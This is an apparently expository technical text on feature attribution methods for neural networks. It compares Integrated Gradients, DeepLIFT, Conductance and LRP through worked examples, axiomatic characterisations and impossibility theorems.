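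The missing factor can also reverse the score's sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a network with a single hidden unit y = −x, whose value is the output. When x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The unit's internal influence is +1, while its conductance is −1. They call the positive score highly undesirable, which is fair if the score is meant to measure the unit's contribution. The score is correct as an average sensitivity, since raising the unit's activation would raise the output.

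More seriously, internal influence depends on the scale of the unit. Suppose we double unit a in the network g, so that a = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1), and halve its outgoing weight, so that g = ReLU(a/2 − b). The network still computes the same function, and a carries the same information. But the internal influence of a falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because the output is now half as sensitive to a. Its conductance is still 1.5, because a changes twice as fast, which cancels the drop in sensitivity. A ranking of hidden units by internal influence can therefore reflect arbitrary differences in scale.

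### Which scores compete with each other

The following table collects the scores on g, and includes gradient times input and gradient times activation for comparison.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −1 | 2 |

| Method | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
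| Total conductance | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

DeepLIFT can score both input pixels and hidden units because its backward pass can stop at any layer that fully determines the target. The direct comparison for Conductance is therefore DeepLIFT at the same hidden layer, not DeepLIFT at the pixels.

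The example g could obscure this distinction, since its two halves contain similar numbers. They match because each hidden unit depends on exactly one input, so any method that passes credit back through the layer without loss must give x₁ and a the same credit. In a real convolutional layer, each unit depends on a patch of the image and each pixel affects many units, so inputs and units don't pair up this way.

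Dhamdhere and colleagues tested Conductance against activation, gradient times activation and internal influence, but not against DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared Conductance with DeepLIFT on hidden units in their 2018 paper.

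## When the scores must coincide and when they can differ

The methods gave different scores on the small network g. In other networks, the architecture and the baseline guarantee that the methods agree, even if the weights are random. This kind of agreement is therefore not evidence of what a network has learned.

### Conductance always adds up to Integrated Gradients

Conductance splits a pixel's Integrated Gradients score into one term per hidden unit in a layer. If every route from the pixels to the logit passes through that layer, the terms add up to the score for every network and every image. Checking that conductances add up to the Integrated Gradients map therefore tests only the software. A mismatch would point to an error in the code, too few integration steps or a connection that skips the layer.

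The formula for total conductance that Shrikumar and colleagues derived in 2018 is a path method for the hidden layer. Let γ(α) be the list of all activations in the layer when the network receives the image x′ + α(x − x′), and let G be the function computed by the layers above. As α goes from 0 to 1, γ(α) traces a curve from the baseline activations to the actual ones. Total conductance integrates the gradients of G along this curve, while Layer Integrated Gradients integrates them along the straight line between the same endpoints. The two methods can therefore differ only if the curve is not straight.

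### Linear models and linear top layers

In a linear model, F(x) = β + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the gradient for input i is wᵢ everywhere. Its average along any line is also wᵢ, so Integrated Gradients gives wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), where xᵢ′ is the baseline value. DeepLIFT's Linear rule gives the same score, and so does resetting the input to its baseline and measuring the change in the output. Gradient times input also gives this score when the baseline is zero. Ancona and colleagues prove this equivalence and report that all the methods they tested gave equivalent results on a small, nearly linear network for classifying film reviews.

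A convolutional network is not linear as a whole, but its last part often is. Suppose that everything above a hidden layer is linear, so that F = β + Σ vⱼyⱼ. The total conductance of unit j is then

∫₀¹ vⱼ · dyⱼ/dα dα = vⱼ · (yⱼ − yⱼ′).

The shape of the curve doesn't affect the score, because when the slope is constant only the change between the endpoints matters. Layer Integrated Gradients and both versions of DeepLIFT also give weight times change in activation. Gradient times activation gives vⱼyⱼ, which is the same if the unit's activation is zero at the baseline.

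GoogLeNet ends this way, with an average over the 7 × 7 positions of each feature map and then a linear layer. If wₖ is the weight from map k to the logit, each unit in the map scores wₖ/49 times its change in activation, and the whole map scores wₖ times the change in its average. Resetting any group of units to their baseline values lowers the logit by exactly the sum of their scores. An ablation experiment on this layer therefore can't rank the methods, because the scores from all of them predict the change in the logit exactly. This guarantee covers only the logit, because explaining the probability adds a softmax, which makes the part above the layer nonlinear.

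### Networks without biases

The next case covers whole networks. Suppose that the convolutional and linear layers have no biases, that all nonlinearities are ReLUs and that the baseline is zero for every input. Multiplying the input by a positive number α then multiplies every activation by α, because ReLU(αt) = α · ReLU(t). The logit scales in the same way:

F(αx) = αF(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The gradient is therefore constant along the path, and its average is the gradient at the actual input:

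IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this result and extend it to max pooling. Scaling all the activations in a pooling window doesn't change which one is largest, so the pooling layer selects the same unit at every point of the path. The result also holds for skip connections, because they only copy and add activations.

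The same holds for hidden units. The activation of unit y grows in proportion to α, so dy/dα equals its final activation, and ∂F/∂y is constant. The unit's total conductance is therefore its gradient times its activation. The curve γ(α) is a straight line, so layer Integrated Gradients gives the same score.

The proof for DeepLIFT uses an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output value backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations. A variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number to the denominator for stability. Ancona and colleagues show that both ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are equivalent to backpropagation with the derivative of each nonlinearity s replaced by another factor, followed by multiplication with the input. We write z for the nonlinearity's argument on the actual input and z⁰ for its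 argument on the baseline.

| Method | Factor at the nonlinearity |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | s′(z) |
| ε-LRP | s(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (s(z) − s(z⁰))/(z − z⁰) |

The LRP row is their Proposition 1, and the DeepLIFT row is their Proposition 2. In LRP, if a unit holds the share r · s(z), its input xⱼ with weight wⱼ receives the fraction wⱼxⱼ/z of that share, which equals r · s(z)/z · wⱼ · xⱼ. This is one step of backpropagation with s(z)/z in place of the derivative, and repeating it layer by layer carries the shares down to the pixels.

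Proposition 3 compares the rows. For a ReLU, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, because s(z)/z and the derivative are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Without biases and with a zero baseline, z⁰ is 0. If s(0) is also 0, the last two rows are the same, so ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT. Both results hold in a ReLU network with no biases and a zero baseline, so DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule reduces to gradient times input there.

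The methods differ again with other nonlinearities. For tanh at z = 2, the derivative is 0.07, but the LRP and DeepLIFT factors are both 0.48. For a sigmoid, s(0) is 0.5, so the LRP factor at z = 0.01 is about 50, while DeepLIFT's is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful maps with sigmoids.

Here every activation is zero on the baseline, so the change in the maximum equals the change in the unit with the largest activation. DeepLIFT's completeness problem with max pooling therefore doesn't arise.

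Removing one bias from the network g brings several methods into agreement. Without the −1, g becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), which outputs 2 at (3, 1). Integrated Gradients, Rescale and gradient times input now all give 3 and −1, and Conductance and layer Integrated Gradients give the hidden units the same scores. RevealCancel still differs, with 2.5 and −0.5, because it evaluates the ReLU with the positive part alone and the negative part alone, and neither state lies on the line from the baseline to the input.

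Networks of this kind can't saturate along the path, because their output rises at a constant rate from the baseline to the input. Every example of saturation in the previous sections used a network with a bias.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without bias terms. They measured the mean relative difference between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

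| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without | Difference between methods with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral by a sum. The column before it is more useful to anyone with an ordinary network, because it shows that the biases in trained classifiers are large enough to make the two methods disagree strongly. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly in these three networks, but Hesse and colleagues advise checking this for each new model.

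Two details decide whether the theorem covers a given network. One is the baseline, which must be zero in the units the network receives. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of the training set first. Zero then stands for a uniform grey image, and a black baseline falls outside the theorem. The other is batch normalisation. At test time, a batch normalisation layer turns its input t into

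c · (t − μ)/√(v + ε) + b,

where c, μ, v, ε and b are fixed numbers. This is a linear function of t plus the constant b − cμ/√(v + ε), which acts as a bias. Programmers often switch off the biases of a convolution that batch normalisation follows, since the normalisation supplies one anyway. A standard ResNet therefore has biases even if none of its convolutions do. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) names the same limits and says that the reduction doesn't extend directly to general baselines or networks with biases.

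### One layer of nonlinearities

Integrated Gradients and Rescale also agree in networks with biases, provided there is only one layer of nonlinearities. The proof is short. Let

F(x) = β + Σⱼ vⱼ · s(zⱼ), with zⱼ = βⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ.

Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, each zⱼ changes at the constant rate Δzⱼ. The average of s′(zⱼ) over the path is therefore Δsⱼ/Δzⱼ, where Δsⱼ is the change in s(zⱼ). That ratio is the Rescale multiplier. Both methods give input i the score

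(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · Σⱼ vⱼ · wⱼᵢ · Δsⱼ/Δzⱼ,

for any baseline and any biases. The same argument applies to a hidden layer with one layer of nonlinearities above it, where Rescale equals layer Integrated Gradients. This is why both methods gave the hidden units of g the scores 2 and −1.

To differ at the pixels, the two methods need at least two nonlinearities in a row. Almost every convolutional network has many more.

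### Two networks for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare g with a second network:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks f and g compute the same function. Their only difference is that f subtracts the 1 after the inner ReLU and g subtracts it before. When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 equals ReLU(x₁ − 1), so the outputs are equal. When x₁ is less than 1, the argument of the outer ReLU is negative or zero in both networks, so both outputs are 0.

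Integrated Gradients uses only the gradients of that function, so it gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0).

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients for f. The inner ReLUs pass x₁ and x₂ through unchanged, so their multipliers are 1. The outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for x₂. The two methods agree because the inner ReLUs never switch between active and inactive along this path, so f behaves like a network with a single ReLU and the proof for one layer applies.

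On g, the scores are 2 and −1, as calculated in the previous section. The inner ReLU now switches on partway between the baseline and the input, so the outer ReLU's argument no longer changes at a constant rate.

The gap can be much larger. At (3, 1.9), both networks output 0.1. Integrated Gradients gives about 0.27 and −0.17 on both. Rescale gives the same scores on f, but 2 and −1.9 on g. Each pair adds up to 0.1, so all of them satisfy completeness.

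Ordinary derivatives avoid this problem because of the chain rule. If we multiply the derivatives along each route from x₁ to the output and add up the products, we get ∂F/∂x₁, which depends only on the function and not on the hidden units used to compute it. Average slopes have no such rule, so the products DeepLIFT forms from them depend on where the network's nonlinearities are.

Sundararajan and colleagues express the failure of the chain rule for finite differences as an inequality between (f₁ − f₀)/(g₁ − g₀) and the product of (f₁ − f₀)/(h₁ − h₀) and (h₁ − h₀)/(g₁ − g₀), where h is an intermediate quantity. The two sides of the printed inequality are equal, because h₁ − h₀ cancels. Finite differences obey the chain rule in a single chain of units. The rule can fail only when the effects of several inputs merge, as those of x₁ and x₂ do in g. The paper's example of f and g correctly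 proves this failure.

f and g test implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function should receive the same input attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that credit for an output has nothing to do with implementation details. They add that training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which one it reaches. Shrikumar and colleagues accept in their 2018 paper that DeepLIFT lacks this property and say it may therefore not always be the better choice.

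A user who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output has less reason to require implementation invariance. At (3, 1.9), removing x₂ raises the output by 1.9, exactly as Rescale's score on g implies. Rescale's scores don't always match the effect of removing an input, though. Its score on f implies a rise of only 0.17 for the same removal.

RevealCancel gives f and g the same scores, but it is not implementation invariant either. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the ReLU receives a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −1, and RevealCancel gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and −0.5. Inserting a linear unit d = x₁ − x₂ before the ReLU leaves the function unchanged, but the ReLU now has a single input, which rises by 2 from its baseline. Under the Linear rule that Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, this whole change is classed as positive. With no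 negative part at the ReLU, the scores become 3 and −1, the same as under Rescale.

Batch normalisation between a convolution and its ReLU is a linear layer of this kind. Under the published rule, RevealCancel would reduce to Rescale at that ReLU unless the user first merged the normalisation into the convolution.

Implementation invariance has a narrower meaning for hidden units, because f and g don't have the same hidden units to compare. Total conductance stays the same if we rewrite the layers below without changing any unit's activation on any image, or rewrite the layers above without changing the function G.

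### When hidden activations follow a curve

Conductance and layer Integrated Gradients can differ only when the activations follow a curve and the layers above combine the units nonlinearly. If G is a sum of separate functions of single units, G₁(y₁) + G₂(y₂) + …, the score of unit j on any path is Gⱼ at its final activation minus Gⱼ at its baseline activation, so the two methods agree.

When both conditions hold, they can disagree about whether a unit contributed at all. Consider a network with one input x, which rises from 0 to 2, and two hidden units:

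u = ReLU(x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)), v = ReLU(x).

The output is ReLU(u + v − 1). Unit u responds most strongly to a medium input.

| x | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The output ReLU is active from x = 0.5 onward. From there u rises by 0.5 and then falls by 1, which gives it a conductance of −0.5. Unit v rises by 1.5 over the same range, so its conductance is 1.5. Layer Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule both give u a score of 0, because u has the same activation on the input as on the baseline, and give v a score of 1.

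The conductance of −0.5 correctly reflects what happened as the input grew, because the decline of u held the output back while v continued to rise. But at x = 2, u is already at its baseline value, so resetting it changes nothing. Dhamdhere and colleagues define conductance along a path of inputs, so the score depends on the intermediate images as well as the final one. For a photograph, the intermediate images are dimmed copies, which may not interest the user.

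### Multiplication between features

Some convolutional networks multiply every activation in a feature map by that map's gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small side branch computes from the image. Neither the Linear rule nor the Rescale rule covers a product of two activations. In Ancona and colleagues' formulation, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for such operations.

They give the function

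h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

as a case in which completeness then fails, and leave the calculation to the reader. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline, the two factors are 2 and 1 and the output is 2. The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the first factor scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the second scores 1 × 2 = 2. Passing these scores back through the ReLUs gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 2 each. They add up to 4, twice the output.

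Integrated Gradients handles the product without a special rule. On the path (3α, α), the first factor is 3α − 1 once α exceeds 1/3. The scores are

- x₁: 3 · ∫ α dα = 4/3
- x₂: ∫ (3α − 1) dα = 2/3

with both integrals running from 1/3 to 1, and they sum to 2.

The error depends on both the baseline and the input. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 and its gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Their product rises from 0 to 3.6. The gradient rule gives the activation 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and the gate 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, a total of 5.2. The excess is the product of the two changes, 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, which the rule counts twice.

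It is easy to write a complete rule for products. If the factors go from p⁰ and q⁰ to p and q, then

pq − p⁰q⁰ = ½(q + q⁰)(p − p⁰) + ½(p + p⁰)(q − q⁰).

The first term can serve as the contribution of p and the second as the contribution of q. In the gating example they are 2.8 and 0.8, which add up to 3.6. Layer Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, because each factor's average along a straight line is the mean of its two end values. Anyone who runs DeepLIFT on a gated network should find out how the software treats products, or at least check that the scores add up to the change in output. Ancona and colleagues advise against using the formulation they analysed on networks with multiplicative gates.

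Multiplication also changes the result for networks without biases. Hesse and colleagues show that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x), Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. Multiplying the outputs of two ReLU branches without biases gives k = 2, so gradient times input is twice the Integrated Gradients score at every pixel, though the two maps still have a correlation of 1. A network with a sigmoid gate does not satisfy this scaling rule for any k.

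### Which layers break the agreement

Sarpong and Commey give a different account in their 2026 survey. They state that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients coincide in the limit of small input changes for networks made of linear layers and monotone nonlinearities. They say that addition, group normalisation, attention and concatenation break the equivalence.

Addition and concatenation don't belong on this list, because DeepLIFT's Linear rule handles both exactly. Addition is a linear operation with weights of 1, and concatenation only places activations side by side. The residual network that Hesse and colleagues trained without biases contains many additions, and Integrated Gradients matched gradient times input on it to within 0.0%. By Proposition 3, Rescale must also match both.

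Group normalisation can make the scores differ because, unlike batch normalisation at test time, it calculates the mean and standard deviation from the image it is processing. If a group contains two activations, 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. Activations of 6 and 2 give the same values. Whenever the first activation is clearly larger, its normalised value is almost exactly 1 and the gradient is practically zero. On an all-zero baseline, the normalised value is 0. A version of DeepLIFT that falls back on the gradient would therefore leave nearly all of the rise from 0 to 1 out of its scores.

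Integrated Gradients is complete here in theory, but the rise happens very close to the baseline. Software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.00001, a 50-step sum recovers only about 3% of the rise.

Attention can also make the scores differ, because it multiplies activations by weights that depend on other activations. The layers that can have this effect, including max pooling, all apply a nonlinear operation to several inputs at once.

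The two methods can disagree even on a network without any of these layers. The network g has only linear layers and ReLUs, but Rescale and Integrated Gradients give it different scores. This conflict disappears in the survey's limit of small changes, where the input is so close to the baseline that no ReLU switches and both methods reduce to the gradient times the change in the input. That limit doesn't cover a photograph compared with a black image, because thousands of ReLUs switch between them. Sarpong and Commey credit the result to Ancona and colleagues, who make the weaker claim, based on experiments, that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients.

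The survey also lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, but f and g are a counterexample. It also says that ε-LRP and gradient times input are not equal when a ReLU network has biases. Proposition 3 does not require zero biases, because the ratio s(z)/z equals the ReLU's derivative whether or not z includes a bias.

### An agreement that can mislead

The minimum of two numbers, which served to introduce RevealCancel, is also a simple model of a network that needs two features at once. Take

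min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. The output is 1. The ReLU's argument is negative all along the path, so the output follows x₁ alone. Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Rescale and gradient times input give the same scores.

Resetting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as resetting x₁ does. A user who saw the three methods agree might still wrongly conclude that x₂ is irrelevant. The methods had to agree because the network has no biases and the baseline is zero.

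The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs can change from their baseline values to their actual ones. If x₁ changes first, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the credit of 1. In the other order, x₁ gets it. The average is one half each, which is also what RevealCancel gives.

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the equal split, and their 2017 paper includes a practical example. They trained a network on simulated DNA sequences to detect whether two short patterns were both present. A biologist looking for patterns that work together would want to see both, but Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes missed the relevance of one. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

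Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference subjective. They call x₁ the critical variable because it alone limits the output. They also object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. Computing it requires evaluating the network on mixtures of the input and the baseline, such as (1, 0), which may not resemble anything in the training data. The number of orders is also enormous, since a 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features to arrange. RevealCancel avoids this second problem because it considers only two parts at each nonlinearity.

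Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1), and Rescale does the same. This is a weakness, because a tiny change in the image can reverse the explanation while the output stays at 1. RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum in both cases.

When the two inputs are equal, the Integrated Gradients scores depend on how the minimum is implemented. At (2, 2), x₁ − x₂ is zero along the whole path, so the minimum has no gradient anywhere on it. Software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 gives scores of 2 and 0 if the minimum is written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but 0 and 2 if it is written as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The proof of implementation invariance does not cover this case because it assumes that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path.

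RevealCancel uses Shapley values, and in this network each of its two parts consists of one input, so its agreement with the Shapley value isn't independent confirmation either. The two can differ when several inputs are in the same part. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (4, 1), both contributions are positive, so they belong to the same part, and RevealCancel divides the output of 2 in proportion to them, into 1.6 and 0.4. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

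## What axioms and theorems allow one to infer

RevealCancel and Integrated Gradients divide the minimum of two numbers differently, but both divisions are complete, so completeness alone can't determine which is better. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could. If a score drops after someone alters an image, the cause may be the unnatural image, a network that behaves oddly or a poor attribution method, and they found no test that distinguishes these causes. They therefore listed further properties, which they call axioms, that an attribution method should have, and argued that these single out Integrated Gradients.

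### The original argument

Besides completeness and implementation invariance, the argument uses two axioms:

- Linearity: if a network computes aF₁ + bF₂, each input's score is a times its score for F₁ plus b times its score for F₂.
- Dummy: if the output doesn't depend on an input at all, that input scores zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that the only methods that satisfy all four axioms are path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They took this result from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, where F is the cost of a joint project, each input is one participant's demand, and the attributions are the participants' shares of the cost.

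"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) adds symmetry preservation to choose among the paths. This axiom requires two inputs to receive the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same actual value and the same baseline value. The paper claims that the straight line is the only path that guarantees this, although the Shapley value also satisfies all the axioms if a method may average over several paths.

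### The gap and its repair

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, compared Friedman's assumptions with the properties of neural networks. Friedman's theorem assumes two things that hold in cost sharing: the total cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody is charged a negative amount. However, a logit can fall as a pixel gets brighter, and attributions can be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks.

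Their counterexample is F = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). On the straight line between them, x₂ stays at 0, so the output stays at 0 and both scores are 0. A detour goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). Raising x₁ while x₂ is 1 adds 1 to the output, and lowering x₂ removes it. The detour therefore gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, although x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. The detour method still satisfies all four axioms.

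Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths and averages over them. On a monotone path, each input moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction. No such path can give a negative score here, because F never falls as the inputs rise, so the 2017 claim is false if "path methods" means monotone ones. If the term also includes non-monotone paths, nobody had proved the claim, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave a version of it as an open conjecture. They found the same gap in two later uniqueness arguments that drew on cost sharing.

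They repair the result by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may receive a negative score if the output never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. For smooth functions, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. In the main step of the proof, they add a linear function of the inputs, steep enough that the sum never decreases. They then apply Friedman's theorem to the sum and use linearity to subtract the added function. The result extends to networks with ReLUs and max pooling, provided that almost none of the paths run along a kink in the function.

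The step from monotone paths to the straight line also had a gap. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with showing in 2021 that other single paths preserve symmetry. For positive inputs and a zero baseline, one such path moves input i along xᵢ · α^(xᵢ) as α goes from 0 to 1. Symmetric inputs with equal values move together, so they get equal scores. For the input (1, 2), the path is the curve (α, 2α²). On F = x₁x₂, it gives scores of 2/3 and 4/3, while Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 1.

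This curved path has the defect that its scores depend on the units of the inputs. If we measure x₂ in units twice as large, the input becomes (1, 1) and the function becomes 2x₁x₂. The path is then straight, and both scores change to 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) excludes such methods with affine scale invariance. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when an input is converted, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. Among methods that use a single monotone path, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation.

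Their other three characterisations don't assume a path:

- Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality, a cost-sharing rule for functions that depend only on the sum of the inputs.
- Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, another condition from cost sharing.
- A rule for dividing products of powers, together with the requirement that the scores for a function's Taylor approximations converge to the scores for the function.

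With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides x₁²x₂ in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of the output and x₂ one third. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the product is zero until both inputs have changed. Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity, and no measurement on the network could show that either division is wrong, so the choice between them is a preference. The uniqueness theorems identify the preferences that lead to Integrated Gradients, and they hold for every function in the class, including a network with random weights.

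The axioms don't guarantee stable scores either. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLUs or max pooling, Integrated Gradients scores can change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring images. In the minimum example, for instance, the scores jump at a tie.

### Where Conductance and DeepLIFT stand

Conductance inherits completeness and linearity from Integrated Gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues also show that a unit has zero conductance if changing it never affects the output, or if changing the inputs never affects the unit. They don't claim that conductance is the only method with these properties.

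The repaired theorem doesn't extend to Conductance because, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out, the hidden activations may follow a path that isn't monotone. In the earlier network with output ReLU(u + v − 1), for example, u rose and then returned to zero. The output never falls when u or v rises, so non-decreasing positivity, applied to the hidden layer, requires nonnegative scores, but the conductance of u was −0.5. Layer Integrated Gradients, which gave 0 and 1, satisfies the axiom.

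DeepLIFT fails the dummy axiom on a larger network that outputs f − g, the difference between the two equivalent networks, which is 0 for every input. The Linear rule subtracts the scores, so at (3, 1) the Rescale rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. These scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, but the dummy axiom requires each to be 0 because neither input can affect the output, and Integrated Gradients does give both inputs 0.

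### Equal scores, opposite responses

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when an attribution method is complete and linear, a positive score for a pixel does not in general imply that brightening the pixel would raise the logit.

A small example shows why. The network computes h(x₁) + x₂, the input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and there are four versions of h.

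| h(x₁) | at 0 | at 0.9 | at 1 | at 1.1 | Score of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B: 3x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C: 2x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: −x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In A, B and C, x₁ receives a score of 1. Raising x₁ slightly increases the output of A, decreases the output of B and leaves C unchanged. In D, x₁ receives a score of 0, although the output responds to x₁ just as strongly as in A.

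Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and both DeepLIFT rules all give the scores in the last column. The methods therefore agree perfectly on B by any of the measures introduced earlier, but someone who compared them could still be wrong about which way the output moves.

The methods agree because their axioms determine the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" in a narrower sense than the axiom above. They require only that, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score equals the score it would get from its own function alone. If that function is h, completeness fixes the score at h(1) − h(0), regardless of the slope of h near either point.

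The general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature's baseline value lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black baseline does for small changes to a bright pixel. Second, the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear, but linear models don't. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any score, the class contains a model that behaves that way and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that score.

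This limits how reliably a user can tell from the scores whether the logit rises or falls with a feature. The user's chance of being right for the least favourable rising model and their chance for the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

### What the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, as complete and linear. They don't mention DeepLIFT or Conductance, so whether the theorem applies to those methods depends on whether they meet its definitions.

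They define an attribution method as a calculation from the function, the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT also depends on how the network computes the function, and it violates their version of linearity in the f − g example, so the theorem does not formally cover it. The conclusion still holds for DeepLIFT because the counterexamples can be built as networks with a separate branch for each input and a sum at the end. On such networks, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as every complete and linear method.

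Conductance summed over a layer's units equals Integrated Gradients at the pixels, so the theorem applies to those sums. A hidden unit's own score also depends on the layers below, which the definition doesn't allow for. But when the layers above compute a sum of functions of single units, each unit's score is the same whichever path is used. If x₁ in the table is a hidden activation instead of a pixel, its conductance is 1 in A, B and C. The exception is a layer with only linear operations above it, where the weight completely determines the response.

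The theorem restricts what a user may conclude from the scores. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms in question, and all complete and linear methods agree in the counterexamples. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

It is also a worst-case result, so scores could still be informative for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an average case for models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for certain baseline distributions. Their proof omits the baseline's mean, so the bound requires that mean to be zero. The bound also excludes a single baseline at zero,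 the usual choice for Integrated Gradients. With that baseline and n = 2, the score is a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between ½ and 1, which happens 15% of the time.

They also tested trained networks, including convolutional ones for handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks and sampled 20 test examples. On the image networks they changed ten sampled pixels one at a time, by up to 10% of the pixel's range. They checked whether the scores predicted if raising a pixel's value would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance on both tasks.

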